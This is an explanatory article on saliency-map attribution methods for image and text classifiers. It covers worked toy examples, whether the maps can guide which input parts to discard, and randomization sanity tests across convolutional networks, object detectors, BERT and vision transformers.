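# Saliency maps: whether they show what a model relies on, and whether they can decide which parts of an input to keep

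## What is a saliency map, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score for how much that part mattered to one output of one model. The input is usually an image, the parts are pixels or small patches, and people view the scores as a heatmap over the image. A procedure that produces such scores is called an attribution method. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made such maps for a deep network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers have since proposed dozens of other methods.

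People use saliency maps in two ways. An engineer or a doctor may look at one to check what a prediction was based on. A program may use the scores to discard low-scoring parts of the input, to shrink a training set or make a model run faster. Both uses rely on the map being faithful, meaning that its scores track what the model's output depends on. People have long disagreed about whether the scores do this, partly because "depends on" has several meanings. Even in a model with two inputs, the output can depend on an input in one sense but not in another.

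### Classifiers, logits and gradients

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a long list of numbers (typically three per pixel, for red, green and blue), and computes one number $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ it can name. That number is the class's logit. A last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Most attribution methods work on the logit, because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the logit for "cat" falls. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using logits to generate images typical of a class, and they also used logits for their saliency maps.

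The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, one for each number in the image. Each is the rate at which the logit changes when only that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of them, which is why so many methods start from gradients. Below, $f$ stands for whichever single output is being studied.

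A very small model is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad x = (1, 1)$$

We can think of $x_1$ as evidence of a dog's ears and $x_2$ as evidence of its muzzle, where either is enough to raise the output to its maximum of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network that behaves this way to illustrate saturation, the flattening of an output once it has enough evidence. The network computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the unit from which engineers build most image classifiers. Several methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features. For photographs it is often a black image; here it is $(0, 0)$, where $f = 0$.

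### What each method computes

The plain gradient map shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each part:

$$\text{Gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The motivation comes from linear models. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is the weight vector $w$, and a large weight means an influential pixel. A deep network is far from linear, so Simonyan and colleagues approximate it with a linear function near the given image and use that function's weights. They then take absolute values and, for colour images, the largest value across the three channels. In the small model, the inputs sum to 2, well above the ceiling, so the gradient is $(0, 0)$.

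Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input, $x_i \,\partial f/\partial x_i$, to turn a sensitivity into a share of the score. In a linear model this gives $w_i x_i$, the amount pixel $i$ adds to the total. In the small model the result is still $(0, 0)$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that where black is coded as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background leaves the ball blank. Multiplying by the image also copies the image's edges into the map, which makes the map look sharper even if the gradient had no edges.

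Integrated Gradients divides the whole difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline among the parts. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it, for a baseline $x'$, as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input. In the small model, that line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each partial derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the change in each coordinate, which is 1, gives scores of $(0.5, 0.5)$.

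They add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rises from baseline to input. This property is called completeness. It doesn't determine the individual scores, since $(0.9, 0.1)$ also adds up to 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one prediction must be divided among as many unknown scores as there are features, so infinitely many answers fit unless we add further conditions. One such condition is symmetry, which requires interchangeable inputs with equal values to get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always satisfies symmetry.

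For a linear model the gradient is $w$ everywhere on the path, so Integrated Gradients gives $w_i (x_i - x_i')$. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mistakenly includes an extra factor of one half in this result. With that factor, the scores would add up to only half of the change in output.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, to remove jitter from the map:

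$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that raw gradient maps look speckled because the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. They found that averaging the maps over noisy copies of the image worked well with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the brightness range, with little visible gain beyond 50 samples. In the small model, the slope is zero unless the noise lowers the sum of the inputs by more than 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$ that happens about twice in ten thousand draws, so both scores are practically zero; with $\sigma = 1$ they rise to about 0.24. The amount of noise therefore determines how local the map is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the method using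 a variant that averages absolute values, but they note that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself, to get a clean picture of the features that push an output up. An ordinary backward pass lets a signal $g$ through a ReLU only if the unit's own input $a$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, require the signal to be positive too:

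$$g_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[a > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[g > 0]\; g$$

They say that the result is an "imputed version" of the gradient, not the true gradient. The small model shows that this result can depend on how the model is written. In the network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the unit is off at $(1, 1)$, and Guided Backpropagation gives $(0, 0)$. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has the same output for all non-negative inputs, but Guided Backpropagation gives $(1, 1)$ because it keeps the positive branch and discards the negative branch that should cancel it. Someone who cares about the model's behaviour would want the same answer from both versions, a requirement Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

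Grad-CAM gives up detail in exchange for a map that differs clearly from class to class. A convolutional network's later layers hold feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record where in the image the network's learned pattern number $k$ turns up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over each grid's $Z$ positions to get a weight, then add up the weighted grids:

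$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The outer ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. For the networks in the Grad-CAM paper, the map was a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretched to the size of the photograph. Multiplying the stretched map by a Guided Backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has fine detail again. The small model has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

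Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered portions of an image and watched what happened to the classifier's output. The score of a patch $p$ is the fall that follows when something neutral replaces it:

$$\text{Occlusion}_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Setting only $x_1$ to 0 leaves the output at $f(0, 1) = 1$, and setting only $x_2$ to 0 also leaves it at 1. Occluding one input at a time therefore gives the saliency map $(0, 0)$, although occluding both inputs changes the output from 1 to 0.

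Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average the effect of adding a part over every order in which the parts could arrive. Write $v(S)$ for the output when the parts in $S$ keep their values and the rest sit at the baseline. With $d$ parts in all,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the small model, whichever input is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that only one solution among additive scores satisfies a short set of desirable properties, and builds the SHAP framework on these values. Calculating them exactly requires the output for all $2^d$ subsets, which is infeasible for an image, so people estimate them.

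Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on this model, but they can differ on others. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input, and so determines the output, all along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

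Attention scores, by contrast, are weights the model computes while producing its outputs. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, represents each word or image patch as a vector and repeatedly updates vector $i$ with a weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ over the others. The weights $a_{ij}$ are the attention scores. They are never negative and sum to 1, so they cannot mark a patch as evidence against an answer. More importantly, the weights are the same whichever output we want to explain, so they would give the same "explanation" for every candidate answer at that step. A patch can also have a high weight and still matter little, because its vector $v_j$ is small or because later layers cancel its contribution. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention patterns led to nearly the same prediction. Attention rollout, a popular refinement, multiplies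 the attention matrices of successive layers to track how the vectors mix through the network, but it also has no term for the output.

### Five meanings of "the model relies on this part"

On the small model, the methods have given scores of $(0, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and, for one version of the network, $(1, 1)$. None of the methods is wrong except Guided Backpropagation, whose scores change with how the network is wired. The others measure different things, so it helps to separate the questions someone might want to answer.

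The output may be *locally sensitive* to a part, meaning that a small change to that part changes the output. Gradients measure this, and SmoothGrad measures it over a wider neighbourhood. At $(1, 1)$ the output is sensitive to neither input.

A part may *contribute relative to a baseline*, meaning that it receives a share of the difference between this output and the output for an empty input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide that difference, and both give each input half. The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is $(1, 0)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, its output is already 1, so there is no difference to divide and both inputs score 0.

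*Removing* a part may change the output. Occlusion measures this change for one patch at a time. In the small model, removing either part alone has no effect, but removing both has the full effect. We also need to state what counts as removal, because a grey square in the middle of a photograph adds something new that can affect the output.

A set of parts is a sufficient subset if *keeping* only those parts preserves the output. Here $x_1$ is sufficient and so is $x_2$, even though each is also dispensable.

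Finally, the claim may be that *a new model could learn from* the part. This depends on the data as well as the model, so $f$ alone cannot settle it. Suppose the correct label is 1 whenever either input is 1. If the training data contain only the pairs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, a new model trained without $x_1$ loses nothing, because $x_2$ carries the same information. If the data also contain $(1, 0)$, the new model cannot distinguish $(1, 0)$ from $(0, 0)$ and must get one of them wrong. $f$ and its saliency map at $(1, 1)$ are the same in both cases.

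A map is faithful only with respect to a stated definition of dependence. The gradient map $(0, 0)$ records local sensitivity exactly, but it is a very bad guide to whether the model needs its inputs. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude from the mathematics that every method of this type builds in choices about references, paths or perturbations, and that a score means little until its user states those choices.

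### Why one ranking cannot say what to discard

Anyone who wants to discard part of an input mostly cares about removal and sufficiency or, with training data, about what a new model could learn. The most commonly used methods measure local sensitivity or contribution, and a contribution score does not imply an answer about removal. A second model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, is a counterexample. Sarpong and Commey use it as their running example, at the same input $(1, 1)$ and with the same baseline.

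| At (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1 · x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Fall in output when one input is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| Output when only one input is kept | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the two models identical maps. Yet one model still works when either input is removed, while the other fails. No rule that uses only these scores can correctly decide for both models whether an input can be removed.

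The Shapley formula shows why. With two inputs, a part's Shapley value is the average of how much the output rises when the part is added to an empty input and how much it falls when the part is removed from the full input. These numbers are 1 and 0 for the minimum, and 0 and 1 for the product, so the Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases and can't distinguish them.

Occlusion does distinguish the two models, but it scores both inputs 0 in the first, so a program that discards everything with a score of 0 destroys the prediction. Either input can be dropped, but not both, which is a fact about the pair. Because the two inputs are interchangeable, any method that treats them alike must give them equal scores, and a cut-off then keeps both or drops both. A program could break the tie at random and keep exactly one, but it would need separate information that one is enough. It could also recompute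 the scores after each removal, since $x_2$ scores 1 by occlusion once $x_1$ has gone. That works here, but it requires a new map for every step. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy (a dog has two ears, and neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other), so choosing a set of regions to keep is a separate problem from scoring each region.

### Faithful and plausible

A map is plausible when it looks right to a person. People easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness, and did so from the start. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and tested their maps by using them to locate objects. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and preferred the method whose highlights were more coherent, for example on the object rather than the background. They judged the maps by eye because, as they acknowledged, there was no ground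 truth to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the speckle in raw gradients might accurately reflect how the network decides. If so, smoothing it away would make the map look better but be less faithful.

But a model may not use what a person would use. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier highlights the snow, which looks wrong to a person. Anyone trying to find the fault would be misled by a map that neatly outlines the animal, even though it looks right. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a butterfly for which their method also highlights the leaf beneath it, and they suggest that the leaf may have contributed to the prediction. A person looking at the map cannot tell whether the model used the leaf or the method highlighted it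 by mistake.

Judging a map by eye can also lead to the opposite error, because a map can look like a good explanation even when it depends very little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed randomizing the model's weights or its training labels and checking whether the map changes. This check does not depend on anyone's idea of what the map should show.

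## Does the map change when the model or its training labels are randomized?

A randomization test in statistics compares a real result with one from scrambled data. Adebayo and colleagues applied the same idea to saliency maps. If a map stays the same after someone destroys what the network learned, it can't help anyone find a fault in that learning.

### The two procedures

In the weight test, the tester computes a trained network's map for an image, replaces learned weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same image and measures how similar the two maps are. In the cascading version, the tester randomizes one layer after another, starting with the layer that outputs the logits and moving towards the input, until no learned weights remain. In the independent version, the tester randomizes a single layer and keeps the learned weights in all the others, which shows whether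 the map depends on that layer.

The label test compares the maps that two networks with the same architecture produce for the same test images. One network is trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 8. The tester trains the second network until it gives the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. It can only do so by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Unlike a network with random weights, it has been trained, but there was no real relation between images and labels for it to learn. If a map for a CT scan stayed the same after training on random diagnoses, it would explain nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

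For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 blocks. They ran both tests on two kinds of small network, convolutional and fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer below.

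### Four measures of similarity

The results depend heavily on how one measures similarity. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the $n$ pixels. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values. Suppose a four-pixel map $(4, 3, -2, -1)$ becomes $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ after randomization. The absolute values are unchanged, so their rank correlation is 1. The signed correlation is 0.2, and its average over all sixteen ways of assigning signs to the randomized map is exactly 0. A heatmap that shows only magnitudes would look the same before and after, even though the second pixel has changed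 from evidence for the class to evidence against it.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in each small window of the two maps, and is 1 when the windows match. The fourth measure compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, makes a histogram of the edge directions in each cell, and correlates the two maps' histograms. The gradients here are changes in brightness across the map, not the gradient of the model.

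Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise to see what a low similarity value looks like. All four measures were below 0.002 in absolute value. A high value therefore means more resemblance than noise would give, but that resemblance could come from the model or from the image.

### What happened to each method

| Method | Weights randomized | Labels shuffled |
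|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Picture persists, signed ranking collapses | Signs change, digit remains visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | – |

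Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the randomization tests, and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The result for Grad-CAM is less clear, because its maps for Inception v3 were among those that changed least by SSIM when the weights were randomized, along with those of the two guided methods. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and blurred, which may raise SSIM whatever the weights are.

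The result for Guided Backpropagation also needs a correction. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of both guided methods identical when early layers were randomized. Those maps do depend on the early layers, so the claim that they never change was too strong. Guided Backpropagation still fails the test, though, because its map stayed identical when Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer of VGG-16, an older 16-layer classifier. The last layer produces the logits, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

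Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fall between the two groups. In maps of a junco photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, so someone looking at these maps could mistake an untrained network for a trained one. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

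The outline persists because both methods multiply by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), and the input doesn't change when the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by multiplying one image by two different random vectors in place of the gradient, and the structure of the image dominated both products. The effect is strongest for MNIST, where the black background always scores 0, so only the digit can appear.

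*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without the multiplier while randomizing the layers in a cascade. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the ordinary version. The paper recommends that users compare the two versions. This takes little extra work, but leaving out the multiplier gives up completeness.

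### Why an untrained network can outline an object

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, so it would fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. When they multiplied images by an edge detector's output, the results also looked much like saliency maps.

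They traced the resemblance to convolution, using a network with one layer. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image $x$, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

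The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine neighbouring units are on. In an area of even brightness, the units are all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the score differs.

A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. Take a filter with the arbitrary weights $(-2, 1, 2)$, whose output at position $i$ is $-2x_{i+1} + x_i + 2x_{i-1}$, and a long row of pixels with brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right. The output is positive everywhere except at the two pixels that meet at the edge, where it is −7 and −3, so those two units are off. Working through the formula gives this gradient along the row:

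$$\dots,\; 1,\; 1,\; -1,\; -2 \;\big|\; 2,\; 3,\; 1,\; 1,\; \dots$$

The map is flat except around the edge, marked by the bar, even though nobody trained the filter to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may hold for networks with many layers. Still, the example shows that a map following an object's outline is poor evidence that the network has learned anything about the object.

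### Why some maps do not depend on the later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested a wider family of methods that replace the ordinary backward pass with their own rules. Nearly all of them failed, most because of how the product of many matrices behaves.

The gradient of the logit for class $k$ is itself a product of matrices:

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^{T} M_1\, W_2^{T} M_2 \cdots W_n^{T} M_n\, v_k$$

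$W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and $M_l$ blocks the signal at ReLU units that are off. The output has no ReLU, so $M_n$ changes nothing. The vector $v_k$ has a 1 for the class being explained and 0 for every other class. The choice of class enters only through $v_k$, at the far end of the product, so it affects the map only if differences between classes remain after every multiplication.

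Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the logit, but each unit divides its score among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. One common version, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. If lower unit $j$ has activation $h_j$ and is connected to upper unit $i$ by weight $w_{ij}$, it receives this share of $i$'s score:

$$Z_{ji} = \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij} h_j)}{\sum_m \max(0,\, w_{im} h_m)}$$

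None of these shares can be negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of more and more non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. A rank-one matrix has the form $c\gamma^{T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma \cdot v)\,c$, a multiple of $c$. The class can therefore change the map's overall scale or sign, but not the pixels' scores relative to one another.

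Two classes, two pixels and one matrix used at every layer are enough to see it happen:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.575 & 0.567 \\ 0.425 & 0.433 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the map for "cat", which starts from $(1, 0)$, and the second is the map for "dog", which starts from $(0, 1)$. After one layer, the cat map favours the first pixel and the dog map favours the second. After four layers, both favour the first pixel by about 57 to 43, because each multiplication shrinks the difference between the columns to 30% of its previous size. If the logits are 10 for cat and 2 for dog, the cat map is about five times as large, but scaling the maps for display removes that difference. A program that kept the higher-scoring pixel would keep the first pixel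 for both classes.

The geometric reason is that multiplying by a non-negative matrix can only mix existing columns in positive amounts. The new columns therefore always lie between the old ones, and the angle between them keeps shrinking. Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^4 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

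keeps the two columns perpendicular however often it multiplies itself, so the maps for the two classes stay distinct.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in their paper on saturation, was the only method with modified backward rules that passed. It tracks positive and negative scores separately, but lets a negative weight turn one kind into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the rest, which is good evidence that it passes because of the mixing. But a version of LRP that weights positive contributions by 2 and subtracts the negative ones still converged in their experiments, so having some negative entries is not always enough to prevent convergence.

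The theorem concerns infinite products, but real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the convergence. They replaced the scores at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back towards the input and computed the cosine of the angle between the results. On 200 ImageNet images, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the modified methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99. On VGG-16, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues think few people noticed this because the usual test images show a single object, so the maps didn't have to distinguish between two classes.

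Engineers have tried to fix these methods by changing the rule in the last layers, for example by using a gradient-like rule there and the non-negative rule in the earlier layers. On VGG-16, the maps then changed when the weights did, but mostly whole areas got brighter or dimmer. The fine detail within each area stayed the same.

Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. Its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, so the theorem about matrix products doesn't apply. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that it approximately reconstructs the input image. They analyse a convolutional network with one hidden layer and random weights. For an image patch $y$, the backward pass adds up the filters $w$ that were active on it, which are those with $w \cdot y > 0$. Random filters point in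 all directions, but the active ones all lean towards $y$, so their average points along $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\,\big] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights. In the ordinary gradient, the next layer multiplies these filters by both positive and negative weights, so they cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative ones, which leaves a picture of the patch that does not depend on the class.

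A trained network's map recovers only part of the image, because the network's convolutional filters respond to some patches and not others. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Each further group of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background from the map. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, loading them into the final, fully connected layers too barely changed the map. This fits the corrected result of the weight test, in which Guided Backpropagation depends on early layers but not on the last one.

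### Object detectors and text

The outcome also depends on the network and the kind of data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three detectors, networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They applied Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each, and scored the changes by eye on features such as texture and artefacts. All four methods got the same high score on EfficientDet-D0 and the same lower score on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, also older, Guided Backpropagation and its SmoothGrad version scored much lower than the other two, and their maps kept a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random.

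Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters more than the choice of saliency method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three detectors. EfficientDet-D0's ranking is doubtful because, as they explain, it contains no ReLU units. Guided Backpropagation therefore has nothing to modify and reduces to the ordinary gradient, which passes anyway. The weight test also used only 15 images, and the results were scored by eye, although the tests were meant to replace visual judgement.

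The label test used SSD, an object detector, trained on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and noise added to the box positions. Every method passed because its maps changed, although for some objects the maps differed only in texture and intensity.

Integrated Gradients can give a similar picture for a photograph after the model is randomized, but its scores for text can change completely. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer for text, to tell positive from negative film reviews, then randomized its layers in a cascade. As soon as they randomized the first layer, the median cosine similarity between the new word scores and the originals fell to near zero, whether or not they multiplied by the input. A word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its vector. The original scores don't persist because positive and negative scores largely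 cancel in this sum and the vectors have no visible outline to carry over.

Researchers have also applied randomization tests to sparse autoencoders, small networks used to extract readable features from language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

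### Recent results for vision transformers

Most of the original work used convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches, have since become common, and recent tests on them give mixed results.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomized ten layers chosen at random. They defined degradation as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so a higher value means the map changed more. They tested two vision transformers, with about 86 million and 303 million parameters, on photographs of cats and dogs.

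| Method | ViT-B/16 (smaller) | ViT-L/16 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Shuffling patches between images | 0.93 | 0.88 |

GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. All the maps changed considerably. Grad-CAM's changed least, both here and on the convolutional networks in the study. A correlation between signed scores falls even when only the signs are scrambled, so the high value for Integrated Gradients doesn't mean that the picture disappeared. Degradation of the gradient map was 0.85 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and nearly 1 for one first trained on ImageNet.

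Researchers who propose new methods for vision transformers now often include the weight test. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows that attention-based maps lose their structure as the attention layers of a small transformer are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations after randomization for a transformer designed to be interpretable, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

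The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own map. Full randomization changed the top tenth of patches almost completely. The overlap between the old and new selections was 0.109, and chance alone would give 0.10. Yet the cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map fails the test. Cosine similarity is misleading here because the scores are never negative and vary little. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary by 20 per cent around the same average have a cosine of about $1/(1 + 0.2^2) = 0.96$. Overlap is the better measure for anyone who plans to keep the highest-scoring patches.

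The measures can also disagree in the opposite way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a new variant of LRP on VGG-16 with random weights in the last three layers. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. The ranking of the pixels hardly changed, so a program that selected pixels by score would have made nearly the same choice with or without what those layers had learned.

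*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass that produces a saliency map as a probability distribution over paths through the network, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and the randomized model. On ViT-B/16, the LRP maps from before and after full randomization still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 and a HOG similarity of 0.469. Yet their path distributions differed about as much as those of two random networks. The backward pass therefore depended on the learned weights, but much of that dependence was lost when the paths were summed into one score per pixel.

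## How much does passing or failing a randomization test prove?

Adebayo and colleagues, and later Sixt and colleagues, advised against methods whose maps hardly change under randomization. Their advice assumes that a map stays the same only if it doesn't depend on the weights. Critics have since found several other reasons a map can stay the same, and shown that a useless map can change.

### Signs and shared zeros

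The first dispute was about Integrated Gradients on MNIST. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that networks with random weights give maps similar to those of trained networks. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

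One was to include pixels that score 0 for every network. Integrated Gradients gives 0 to any pixel that equals the baseline, and with a black baseline that covers nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image. Once absolute values have removed the signs, all these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps. Suppose a share $k$ of the pixels scores 0 in both maps and the other scores are unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then about

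$$\rho \approx \frac{3k}{1 + k + k^2}$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 per cent are, so two unrelated networks would seem to agree closely. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer, and stayed there. It didn't reach zero because each score still includes the brightness of its pixel. Multiplying digits by random vectors gave almost the same correlation, 0.424.

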